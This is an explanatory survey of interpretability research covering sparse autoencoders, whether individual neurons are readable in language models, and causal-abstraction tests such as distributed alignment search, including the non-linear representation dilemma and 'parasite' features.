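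The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, which pushes the SAE to reconstruct each vector from few latents. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Some later versions drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest latents.

The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the language model on a large body of text and save the activation vectors from one layer.
2. Start the SAE with random weights.
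3. Pass a batch of saved vectors through it and compute L.
4. Change every weight of the SAE slightly in the direction that lowers L, then rescale each column of W_dec to length 1. Without the rescaling, the SAE could shrink f and enlarge the columns to match, which would lower the penalty without making anything sparser.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new batches until the loss stops improving.
6. For each latent, collect the passages on which it fires most strongly and describe what they have in common.

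The language model itself does not change, and human judgement enters only at the last step.

In the three-feature example, an SAE with three latents could use w₁, w₂ and w₃ as both its encoder rows and its decoder columns, with every constant at zero. It would recover any feature perfectly when only that feature was on. When features 1 and 2 were both on, it would output 0.5 for each and reconstruct a vector half as long as the original. The penalty also lowers the latents' outputs slightly. For a single feature of strength 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.1 the latent outputs 0.95 instead of 1.

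We can see these errors because the right answer in the example is known. For a language model it isn't known, so researchers judge a dictionary by its reconstruction error, its sparsity and whether its latents make sense to them. None of these measures guarantees that the latents are the units the model computes with. SAEs trained with different seeds also learn partly different dictionaries, as discussed in a later section.

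It is also unclear how large a dictionary would need to be. Olah describes one with 13 million latents, trained on activations of Anthropic's model Claude. It had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood contains at least a hundred such places, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, most of them very rare. That inference assumes that each place Claude knows has its own feature. If Claude instead represents a coffee shop by combining more general features, the number could be much smaller.

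### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting happens when researchers enlarge a dictionary. A small dictionary might have a single latent for cars. A larger one might replace it with separate latents for taxis and sports cars, because taxis and sports cars have somewhat different activation vectors, which separate latents reconstruct more accurately. Both dictionaries describe the same network, so the number of features a researcher finds depends partly on how many latents she chose to train.

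Absorption is harder to notice, because the general latent remains but develops gaps. Suppose a network represents "animal" and "dog" with perpendicular directions a and d of length 1, and its activation vector for a dog is a + d. An SAE could reconstruct this vector by firing an "animal" latent and a "dog" latent at strength 1 each, for a total activity of 2. Or it could learn a single "dog" latent that points along a + d, which needs a strength of only √2, about 1.41. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the second solution, in which the "dog" latent has absorbed the "animal" direction. The "animal" latent still fires for cats and horses but not for dogs. Someone who read only the passages where it fires would see only animals and have no reason to suspect a gap.

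Anthropic's researchers distinguish a latent's specificity from its sensitivity. Specificity is how likely the concept is to be present when the latent fires, and sensitivity is how likely the latent is to fire when the concept is present. Researchers can check specificity by reading passages on which the latent fires, but to check sensitivity they must find instances of the concept independently. In the same Anthropic updates, Turner, Jermyn and Batson had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 text snippets for relevance to each of four concepts that an earlier study had matched to latents. One concept, the Golden Gate Bridge, was too rare to yield enough examples. The other three concepts did not describe their latents perfectly, and there was some evidence that several latents together cover a broad topic. A latent that seems to match a concept on its strongest examples may therefore be only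 part of the network's representation of that concept.

### Features that fit no single dictionary

Using an SAE also assumes that one list of directions is enough to describe everything the network does with a layer. The linear representation hypothesis does not imply this. For example, a language model might represent 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space whose dimensions stand for attributes such as size and furriness. Each animal would have its own direction, a particular mixture of these attributes. Some parts of the model might use the animal directions, for example to retrieve the fact that elephants live in Africa, while others use the attributes, for example to predict that a furry animal may trigger an allergy.

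One can write the activation vector for an elephant as the "elephant" direction or as a sum of 50 attributes, but adding the two descriptions would count the elephant twice. Halving both would fix the total, but each strength in the dictionary would be half the value the model uses. A dictionary of animals would also make the mechanism that uses size look like 1,000 small connections, and a dictionary of attributes would similarly complicate the mechanism that recalls facts about elephants.

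One objection is that such a model has no separate concept of an elephant, only a set of attributes that usually occur together. It could not, for instance, represent an elephant with all the attributes of a rabbit. But if some part of the model responds specifically to the elephant's mixture of attributes and uses it to retrieve facts about elephants, an explanation based only on the separate attributes leaves out something the model does. Experiments would have to show how common such cases are in real models. If they are common, researchers would do better to start with the model's computations and find which directions each one uses than to start by breaking up the activations.

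### Neurons as a sparse basis

In 2026 several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reported that Llama 3.1 8B relies on about as few neurons as SAE latents for a simple grammatical task. The model was given sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", after which it should prefer "have" to "has".

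They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on this preference, using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types, and tested the top-ranked set on 40 new pairs. To test a set C, they fixed everything outside it at its average activation and measured m(C), the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verbs. The faithfulness of the set is

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

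where m(M) is the result for the whole model and m(∅) the result when every unit is at its average. A value of 1 means that the set alone reproduces the model's preference. They also ran the reverse test, in which they averaged out the set and left the rest intact. Here the same ratio should be 0, because otherwise the set has missed something that the model can use.

About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both tests. Arora and colleagues explain that earlier comparisons favoured SAEs because they measured the output of an MLP layer. That output sums the contributions of all the layer's neurons, so its coordinates are not neurons. Measuring the neurons directly made the sets about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each neuron's effect then closed the remaining gap with SAEs that had eight times as many latents as the layer's output has dimensions.

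The result removes one argument for dictionaries, that only they give small explanations. Neurons also have the advantage of being part of the model, whereas an SAE's reconstruction leaves an error that nobody can interpret. But a small set of neurons is not necessarily easy to interpret. The grammatical test would give the same result if each of the 200 neurons also had five unrelated functions in other sentences. However, Arora and colleagues report that small groups of neurons encode recognisable steps in answering questions about state capitals, such as going from a city to its state, and that changing these neurons changes the answer.

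### The claim that networks are already clean

In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* made a much broader claim. Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, now argues that the field, himself included, misread its classic evidence for superposition. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial interest in the field's outlook. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks about buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

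*Zoom In* describes a circuit in the image network InceptionV1 in which a car detector appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. Olah, Cammarata and their colleagues thought the network was storing "car" as a combination of neurons that later neurons would read out. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads the combination, and says that to his knowledge nobody has published a second circuit with the same structure. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, he also reinterpreted the neuron that responds to cats and cars, concluding that it detects a V shape common to both.

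Cammarata's stronger evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. The last layer of the original had almost no neurons that he could easily interpret. He kept the network's size and training data the same but made the kind of architectural changes that developers now use to help deep layers learn. In the new version, he found 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had forced the mixtures, they should have persisted in a network of the same size. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, but these did not combine unrelated things. Larger versions had several narrower neurons in place of one broad one. This resembles feature splitting in SAEs, so dictionaries may not be unusual in having units that depend on how many are available.

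For language models the evidence is less developed. An MLP neuron in most recent models computes two weighted sums of the vector h that it receives, g·h and u·h, and outputs

SiLU(g·h) × (u·h),

where SiLU is a smoother relative of ReLU. The first factor acts as a gate that is nearly closed when g·h is very negative. The second can have either sign, so the neuron's output can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata calls these the neuron's two poles and describes them separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimated that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, that another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and that they do not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent.

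In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7 per cent of the neurons in an older model were interpretable, by its most generous measure. The models, tools and criteria have changed since, so the difference between 1.7 and 90 per cent does not show how much more interpretable the networks themselves have become. Cammarata says the new figure depends on how weak activations are handled and what counts as a single concept, and he warns against treating it as precise.

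Whether a neuron is polysemantic depends on what counts as one concept. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron acquires new triggers related to its existing ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself" as well, which does not contain "iy". This history explains why the triggers share a neuron, but "iy" and "do it yourself" are not a single human concept, and someone who saw only the trained neuron might reasonably call it polysemantic. A determined observer can also find a connection between almost any two things after the fact, so a new prediction would be a better test. If the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape, it should also fire for other objects with that shape and stop firing for cats and cars photographed with the V hidden.

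*Media Monitor* also summarises the reactions of three other researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch and did not think it made the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall outlook. Hilton's 0.01 per cent need not contradict Cammarata's 90 per cent, because knowing a neuron's main function is only a small part of understanding how a model produces an answer. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

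### Tests on language models

In November, Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire published a more technical companion. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The researchers report three main results.

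- **Few neurons matter at a time.** Ablating the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert-neuron activations raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 2.9 per cent.
- **Most neurons have one main role.** The researchers traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal importance. One neuron was mainly about Colorado but had a rare mode for tornadoes.
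- **Short descriptions predict when neurons fire.** AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it, which the researchers then tested in three ways.

In the first test of the descriptions, another model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time. This was a fairly easy test because the comparison passages were random text. Even a description as loose as "American states" would probably distinguish the Colorado neuron's passages from random ones. In a harder test, the researchers ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values that a model had predicted, token by token, from the description. This undid 73 per cent of the damage that replacing those activations could have undone at best. Finally, text that a model wrote from a description made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a sample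 of 10 billion tokens. This shows that the description captures something that activates the neuron, though it may not capture everything that does.

The evidence is best for strong activations. Neurons had most of their effect when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and the descriptions also worked best there. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. A neuron's description could also be accurate on ordinary text but miss the trigger that matters in a situation unlike the training data. This is a concern because one original purpose of interpretability, as testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, was to explain and anticipate surprising behaviour, including in such situations.

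In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) interpret a neuron by what it adds to the residual stream as well as by the inputs that activate it. A neuron always adds a multiple of one fixed vector. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, one neuron adds "John" both in a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron would seem polysemantic to someone who looked only at its inputs, and an automated description based on those inputs does not mention John.

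Shone and Dunlap, who worked at Anthropic, answer three common objections to treating neurons as the units that carry concepts. The first is that neurons mix unrelated concepts, but they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. The second is that representations change from layer to layer, but the vector that a neuron adds kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. The third is that models spread facts over many neurons. They found that this was true, since they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

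The 1 per cent figure covers only unrelated concepts that a neuron adds at the same moment, so it does not conflict with Cammarata's estimate that about 7 per cent of poles have two related jobs. It could miss a neuron that serves one purpose in some sentences and an unrelated purpose in others. The number of concepts also depends on whether one examines a neuron's inputs or its output. The "John" neuron, for example, has one output, a name, but two subjects that lead to it.

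### How many neurons a model needs

The sparsity figures from Tigges and colleagues all come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, of which 17 were dense, meaning that every token passes through all the neurons, and six were mixtures of experts. For each model, it measured how many of the strongest neurons had to be kept on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed on each token still rose about twentyfold.

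| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The replication also found that the 7.8 per cent figure for Goodfire's own model leaves out a shared expert, which every token passes through and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Counting that expert's neurons raises the share of active neurons their method keeps to about 18 per cent. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to stay within the same loss to 12 per cent.

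Some of the apparent selectivity of an expert's neurons may also come from the router, which sends them only certain tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the router's choice depends much less on what the token is, so the result may not carry over.

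These counts do not refute the claim that most neurons have one main job, which inneratom-ai plan to test separately. But even if the claim were true and every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had an accurate label, a nearly complete account of how the model processes one token would involve 286,000 neurons. Explaining one particular behaviour may take far fewer. For Arora and colleagues, 200 neurons were enough because those neurons only had to determine the choice between two forms of a verb, and because the other neurons stayed at their average values instead of going to zero.

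Even if neurons were readable and there were little superposition among them, there would still be superposition in the residual stream. Far more neurons write to the stream than it has dimensions. If most of these neurons serve distinct functions and add distinct vectors, the stream must carry more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be perpendicular. Directions and dictionaries would then still be useful in the stream, whose individual coordinates have no special status.

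A combination of neurons can be meaningful even when each neuron is readable on its own. The two middle neurons in network A have simple descriptions, "neither" and "both", but the network's answer depends on their sum. Combining neurons seems to help in language models too. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected individual neurons to detect harmful text and to steer models. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which can combine evidence from many neurons.

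## What it takes for a network to implement an algorithm

Finding an algorithm's quantities inside a network is not enough to show that the network carries out the algorithm. Philosophers faced a version of this problem decades before interpretability researchers did, when they asked what makes it true that a brain or a computer runs one program rather than another.

### When everything computes everything

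One early answer was that a physical system runs a program if its states can be mapped to the program's states so that the system goes through them in the right order. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this makes running a program trivial. For example, a program might pass through the states A, B, A and C. A rock also passes through a series of states as it warms up, no two of them exactly alike. If we map the rock's first and third states to A, its second to B and its fourth to C, then by this definition the rock has run the program. We can construct such a mapping for any other program in the same way.

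This mapping covers only what happened, but a program also determines what would have happened with a different input. In 1996 David Chalmers therefore proposed a stricter requirement, that the system have separate parts corresponding to the separate parts of the program's state, and that the causal relations among those parts match the program's rules. The rock fails because its parts do not affect one another in that way.

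*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) makes the idea of matching causal structure precise enough to test on neural networks.

### Causal abstraction

Their account treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. Running the model means applying the rules in order, starting from the inputs. An intervention overrides a variable's rule, usually by fixing the variable at some value.

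Let L be the network and H the algorithm. To relate them, one needs a function τ that translates states of L into states of H, and a function ω that translates interventions on L into interventions on H. The two models match if

τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm.

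In the simplest case, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons, no two groups overlap, and a fixed rule turns the activations in a group into the variable's value. Some neurons may belong to no group. If interventions on the groups also match interventions on the variables, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network.

### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task from animal psychology. The subject sees two pairs of objects and must say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but other primates have not shown that they can. An obvious algorithm sets B₁ to 1 if the first two objects are the same and to 0 otherwise, sets B₂ in the same way for the other two, and answers C = 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

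Their hand-built network has four inputs, each 0 or 1 here. The first layer computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

Write a for h₁ + h₂ and b for h₃ + h₄. Each sum is 0 if its pair matches and 1 if it doesn't. The second layer and the output are

k₁ = ReLU(a − b), k₂ = ReLU(b − a), k₃ = ReLU(a), k₄ = ReLU(b),

y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄).

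| First pair | Second pair | a | b | y | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (alike) |
| Same | Different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 (not alike) |
| Different | Same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 (not alike) |
| Different | Different | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (alike) |

To align the network with the algorithm, we assign h₁ and h₂ to B₁, which is 1 when h₁ = h₂. We assign h₃ and h₄ to B₂, which is 1 when h₃ = h₄, and y to C, which is 1 when y = 0. We don't assign the four neurons of the second layer to any variable.

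The table shows only that the network gives the right answers. An interchange intervention tests the steps in between. In this example, the base input is 1, 1, 0, 1. Its first pair matches and its second doesn't, so the first layer gives (0, 0, 0, 1) and y is 0.01, "not alike". The source input is 0, 1, 1, 1, for which the first layer gives (0, 1, 0, 0). We then run the network on the base input again, but copy h₁ and h₂ from the source. The first layer becomes (0, 1, 0, 1), so a and b are both 1, y is 0 and the answer changes to "alike".

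The algorithm gives the same result. On the base input, B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 0, and on the source input, B₁ is 0. Replacing the base's B₁ with the source's makes B₁ and B₂ both 0, so C is 1. Every other swap of this kind will also match, because the later layers depend on the first layer only through a and b.

### Variables spread over many neurons

Training rarely produces a network that represents each variable in its own group of neurons. When Geiger and another group of collaborators trained a network on the same task, they could not find separate groups of neurons for B₁ and B₂. They found both variables only after rotating the space of a layer's activation vectors, where each variable corresponded to a set of directions.

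A network implements an algorithm if one can recode the network's activations, without losing information, so that the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the recoded network. The recoding function is called the alignment map, usually written φ. Whether a network implements an algorithm therefore depends on which alignment maps one allows, for example only rotations, any invertible linear function, or any invertible function.

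Geiger and colleagues give an example of how much a translation can change. Their circuit computes D₁, whether the first pair matches, and then computes the final answer, D₂, from all four inputs in a single step. It never compares the second pair on its own. But the second pair matches exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal, so recoding D₁ and D₂ as B₁ and B₂ turns the circuit into the three-step algorithm. This translation requires peculiar interventions. To imitate setting B₁ to 1, one has to fix D₁ at 1 and also replace the rule for D₂ with one that compares only the second pair. One can reasonably object that this rewrites the circuit instead of revealing what it does.

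### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a method for finding an alignment map by training. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer of the network, and how many recoded coordinates to reserve for each variable. The procedure is then as follows:

1. Pick a base input and a source input. Run the algorithm on the base input with the variable's value taken from the source, and record the answer.
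2. Run the network on both inputs and apply φ to the two activation vectors.
3. Copy the reserved coordinates from the source to the base, undo φ, and let the network finish its run.
4. Adjust φ slightly to make the algorithm's answer more probable. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. Repeat with many pairs, then test φ on new ones.

In the original method, φ is a rotation. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the intervention as rotating both representations, swapping the aligned subspace and rotating back, and identifies this as the advance over methods that look for a variable in particular neurons. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of test pairs on which the network's answer agrees with the algorithm's.

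Network A, the XOR network from earlier sections, is small enough to score by hand against the algorithm that checks whether the two inputs are equal and then reverses the result. If we assign "equal" to the "neither" neuron alone, the network agrees with the algorithm on 11 of the 16 possible pairs of base and source, or 69 per cent. If we rotate the activation space by 45 degrees and assign "equal" to the diagonal, which carries h₁ + h₂, the network agrees on all 16. With base 0, 1 and source 0, 0, for example, the swap gives the activation vector (0.5, 0.5), and the output changes from 1 to 0 as it should.

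The procedure compares only final answers and never directly checks that the reserved coordinates hold the variable's value in an ordinary run. It also trains φ to produce the agreement that the score then measures, so the score's value as evidence depends heavily on how flexible φ is.

### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no restriction on φ the test is empty. Their theorem needs five assumptions:

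- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same activation vector in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

If these conditions hold, then for any algorithm that solves the same task, there is an alignment map under which the network implements that algorithm. The network and the algorithm then match exactly under every intervention that copies values from runs on other inputs.

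The proof relies on the freedom to choose φ. A layer produces only countably many activation vectors, but a single coordinate can take uncountably many values, so φ can recode the vectors to make each coordinate identify the whole input on its own. The coordinate reserved for a variable then determines that variable's value, as does every spare coordinate.

Suppose a researcher copies the reserved coordinate from input 7 into a run on input 12. The result has the serial number 7 in that coordinate and 12 in the others. No real input produces this combination, so φ can still be defined to pair it with an activation vector from which the network gives the answer that the algorithm would give after the same swap. There are uncountably many such vectors, so every combination can have its own, and φ remains invertible.

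The alignment map stores the algorithm's answers, much as the mapping from the rock's states stored the program, and the network never computes the variable. Chalmers's stricter conditions do not prevent this, because the interventions have the effects that the algorithm predicts.

### Alignments with untrained networks

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to learn in practice, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn some, using invertible neural networks as alignment maps for Pythia language models. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The candidate algorithm checks whether the names follow the order ABAB or ABBA and picks the recipient accordingly.

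Sutter and colleagues reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100 per cent with untrained, randomly initialised models at all four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million weights. These models cannot do the task, and the two smallest cannot do it even after training. The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, so it does not cover them. They can still score perfectly because the score counts only runs with an intervention, and in those runs φ can supply the right answer.

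A simple extra check rules out the untrained models. An algorithm that solves the task should predict what the network does when nobody intervenes, and here it doesn't. Another experiment is harder to dismiss, because the networks in it did solve their task and the researchers knew which algorithm they used. The task was to compute a logical formula about three pairs of objects, which one can evaluate in two ways:

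- **And-Or-And:** check whether pairs 1 and 2 both match, check whether pairs 2 and 3 both match, and answer yes if either check succeeds.
- **And-Or:** check whether pair 2 matches, check whether pair 1 or pair 3 matches, and answer yes if both checks succeed.

Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use And-Or-And, with its intermediate results in a chosen layer. At that layer, linear maps gave a perfect score for And-Or-And but only about 75 per cent for And-Or. For a network trained to use And-Or, linear maps gave a perfect score for And-Or and about 65 per cent for And-Or-And. They therefore identified the right algorithm both times. With non-linear maps, both algorithms appeared to fit both networks almost equally well.

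Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly. If they allow any map, almost any algorithm passes the test, and they have no principled way to set a limit between these extremes. Researchers face a similar choice when they decide how powerful a probe to use.

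How often the dilemma arises depends on how often networks encode variables non-linearly. In one clear case, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store each symbol in the direction of a vector and the symbol's position in the vector's order of magnitude. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues think there is strong evidence that some concepts are non-linear, but the disagreement is partly about terminology. Sutter and colleagues count the circle of weekdays as non-linear, whereas Geiger and colleagues classify it as a multidimensional linear feature.

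### What generalisation rescues

Geiger and colleagues are inclined to keep the permissive definition and accept that, with unrestricted maps, a network implements every algorithm that fits the theorem's assumptions. Their reason is that the map gives real control, since someone who has it can set one variable, leave the others alone and get the result that the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every true claim of implementation explains much.

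They argue that such control would be enough if the only aim were to account for a fixed list of inputs and outputs. But researchers usually want to know what a network will do on inputs they haven't tried, after further training, or on a task whose boundaries are vague. Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If she uses the three-step algorithm, she should also be able to compare pairs of arrows, provided she can tell up from down. If she can't, whatever in her tracks "same" works only for a limited range of things.

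The hand-built network has a limit of this kind. The abstraction is exact for inputs of 0 and 1 but can fail for other numbers. For example, neither of the pairs (0, 1) and (0, 200) matches, so the network should answer "alike". But a is 1 and b is 200, so y is 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01, and the network answers "not alike".

One could also say that the network exactly implements a different algorithm, which makes an odd exception for pairs whose differences are very unequal. On that description, the network has made no mistake. Harding's criteria for representation require that misrepresentation be possible, but to say that the network misrepresented something, one has to prefer a simpler algorithm that fits slightly less well. Geiger and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that simpler algorithms may predict better, which would justify preferring them.

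There is some evidence that generalisation separates real alignments from spurious ones. In the experiment on names, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer align the untrained model, while the trained model still aligned perfectly with a non-linear map and reasonably well with a linear one. Geiger and colleagues also cite work by Huang and others in which variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a model would handle variants of a task, such as a price in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

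Testing for generalisation helps less when the question is which of two algorithms a competent network uses. The scores in the And-Or experiment came from freshly sampled inputs, yet with non-linear maps they still did not distinguish the algorithms. Inputs of a new kind might do so, but only if the two algorithms, or their maps, lead to different predictions on those inputs.

Geiger and colleagues also suggest that an alignment will generalise only if it relies on vehicles "native to how the system works". This seems right, but it restates the problem, since the alignment was meant to find out which vehicles are native. They expect the appropriate limits on maps to vary between kinds of system and task. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) takes an abstraction as given and examines which changes of representation are guaranteed to preserve it, so it can't establish that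 the abstraction was right to begin with.

The argument that spurious maps are hard to find is weaker. Geiger and colleagues mention that Sutter and colleagues struggled to learn the maps the theorem guarantees. This happened with only one algorithm for the pairs task, which begins by copying the first object and whose score stayed near 50 per cent. Training found the maps for the other algorithms without much trouble.

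In practice, the main protection has been to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues recommend this when there is reason to think the features are linear.

### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that linear maps can fail too. They begin with a thought experiment about a language model that correctly makes verbs agree with the number of their subjects, so both "the man" and "the woman" take "is". Some direction in one of the model's layers controls the choice between "is" and "are". They then add a neuron to that layer that is −1 for a male subject and 1 for a female one. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before.

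One false hypothesis is that the subject's gender determines the verb's number, with "is" for men and "are" for women. In this example, each activation vector has two coordinates, the value of the inert neuron and the position along the number direction, where negative values lead to "is" and positive ones to "are". "The man" gives (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" gives (1, −0.5). A rotation can pick out the diagonal between the two axes as the supposed gender variable. The woman's vector minus the man's is (2, 0), and the component of this difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). An interchange intervention adds that component to the man's vector, giving (0, 0.5), and the model switches to "are".

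The false hypothesis has passed the test. The inert neuron's activation differed between the two sentences, the number direction changed the verb, and only the alignment map connected the neuron to the direction. Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature.

A rotation works here because the gap between the genders is large compared with the distance to the plural side. If "the man" and "the woman" were both at −2 along the number direction, the same swap would reach only −1, and the verb would stay singular. Other linear maps are less constrained. For any invertible linear map with one reserved coordinate, the intervention has the form

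h_new = h_base + (r·(h_source − h_base))w,

where r is the direction along which the map measures the difference and w is the direction along which it makes the change. A rotation forces r and w to be the same, but a general linear map requires only that r·w = 1. With r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 2), the man's vector moves from (−1, −2) to (1, 2), well into the plural region.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs into two groups, another direction controls the output, and the groups are compact and far enough apart. The two directions can be unrelated. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

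Makelov and colleagues described a related illusion in 2024, involving two directions. One distinguishes the inputs but has no effect on the output. The other could change the output but is dormant, meaning that it does not vary on ordinary inputs. Patching along a direction between the two activates the dormant one. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may also lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so an intervention that uses such directions is not necessarily misleading. That dispute does not affect parasite features, because both directions may be active in ordinary runs and serve real purposes. The mistake is to treat them as one variable. Sutter and colleagues regard the earlier illusion as a special case.

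### Parasites in trained models

To look for parasites in trained models, Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, which rotate the whole space and then apply a further linear function to just two coordinates. In Pythia-1b, these maps aligned the false gender rule with strong effects on the verb across many layers, while plain rotations worked less consistently. The pattern was similar in Qwen2-1.5b, where the swap multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17 in the best layer, against 8 for rotations. In GPT-2 Medium, however, rotations did as well as the more flexible maps, multiplying the odds by about 13 against 12, so the standard version of DAS, which uses rotations, can also find parasites.

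They also plotted how the output changed as they moved activations along the two coordinates. Male and female subjects separated along one diagonal, while singular and plural outputs separated along the other. In real subject-verb number agreement, by contrast, singular and plural subjects lay inside the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

The gender rule is implausible, but researchers had seriously proposed that models use a "carry" variable in addition. When a person adds 27 and 64, the last digits sum to 11, so they carry a one and get 91. If a model does the same, replacing its carry value with the value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change its answer to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99 per cent of two-digit sums right, but the more flexible maps appeared to find one.

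Two further tests suggest that they had found a parasite. In the first, removing the two-dimensional subspace lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at about 99.1. The drop is slightly larger than the random variation, and other parts of the model may have compensated for the loss, so this test is inconclusive. In the second, more telling test, Sutter and colleagues trained maps to make the presence or absence of a carry change the answer by n instead of 10, for every n from 1 to 9. Each map worked at least 96.6 per cent of the time. No sensible method of addition changes the answer by 7 when there is a carry, so the success with 10 is not evidence that the model uses a carry variable. The model might still use one, encoded non-linearly.

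Parasites can also pass the kind of generalisation test that the untrained models failed. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues made the topic of a review, food or entertainment, control whether Llama called it positive or negative. They tested the map on nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in training, and swapping the topic still made the intended label about 37 times more probable relative to the other.

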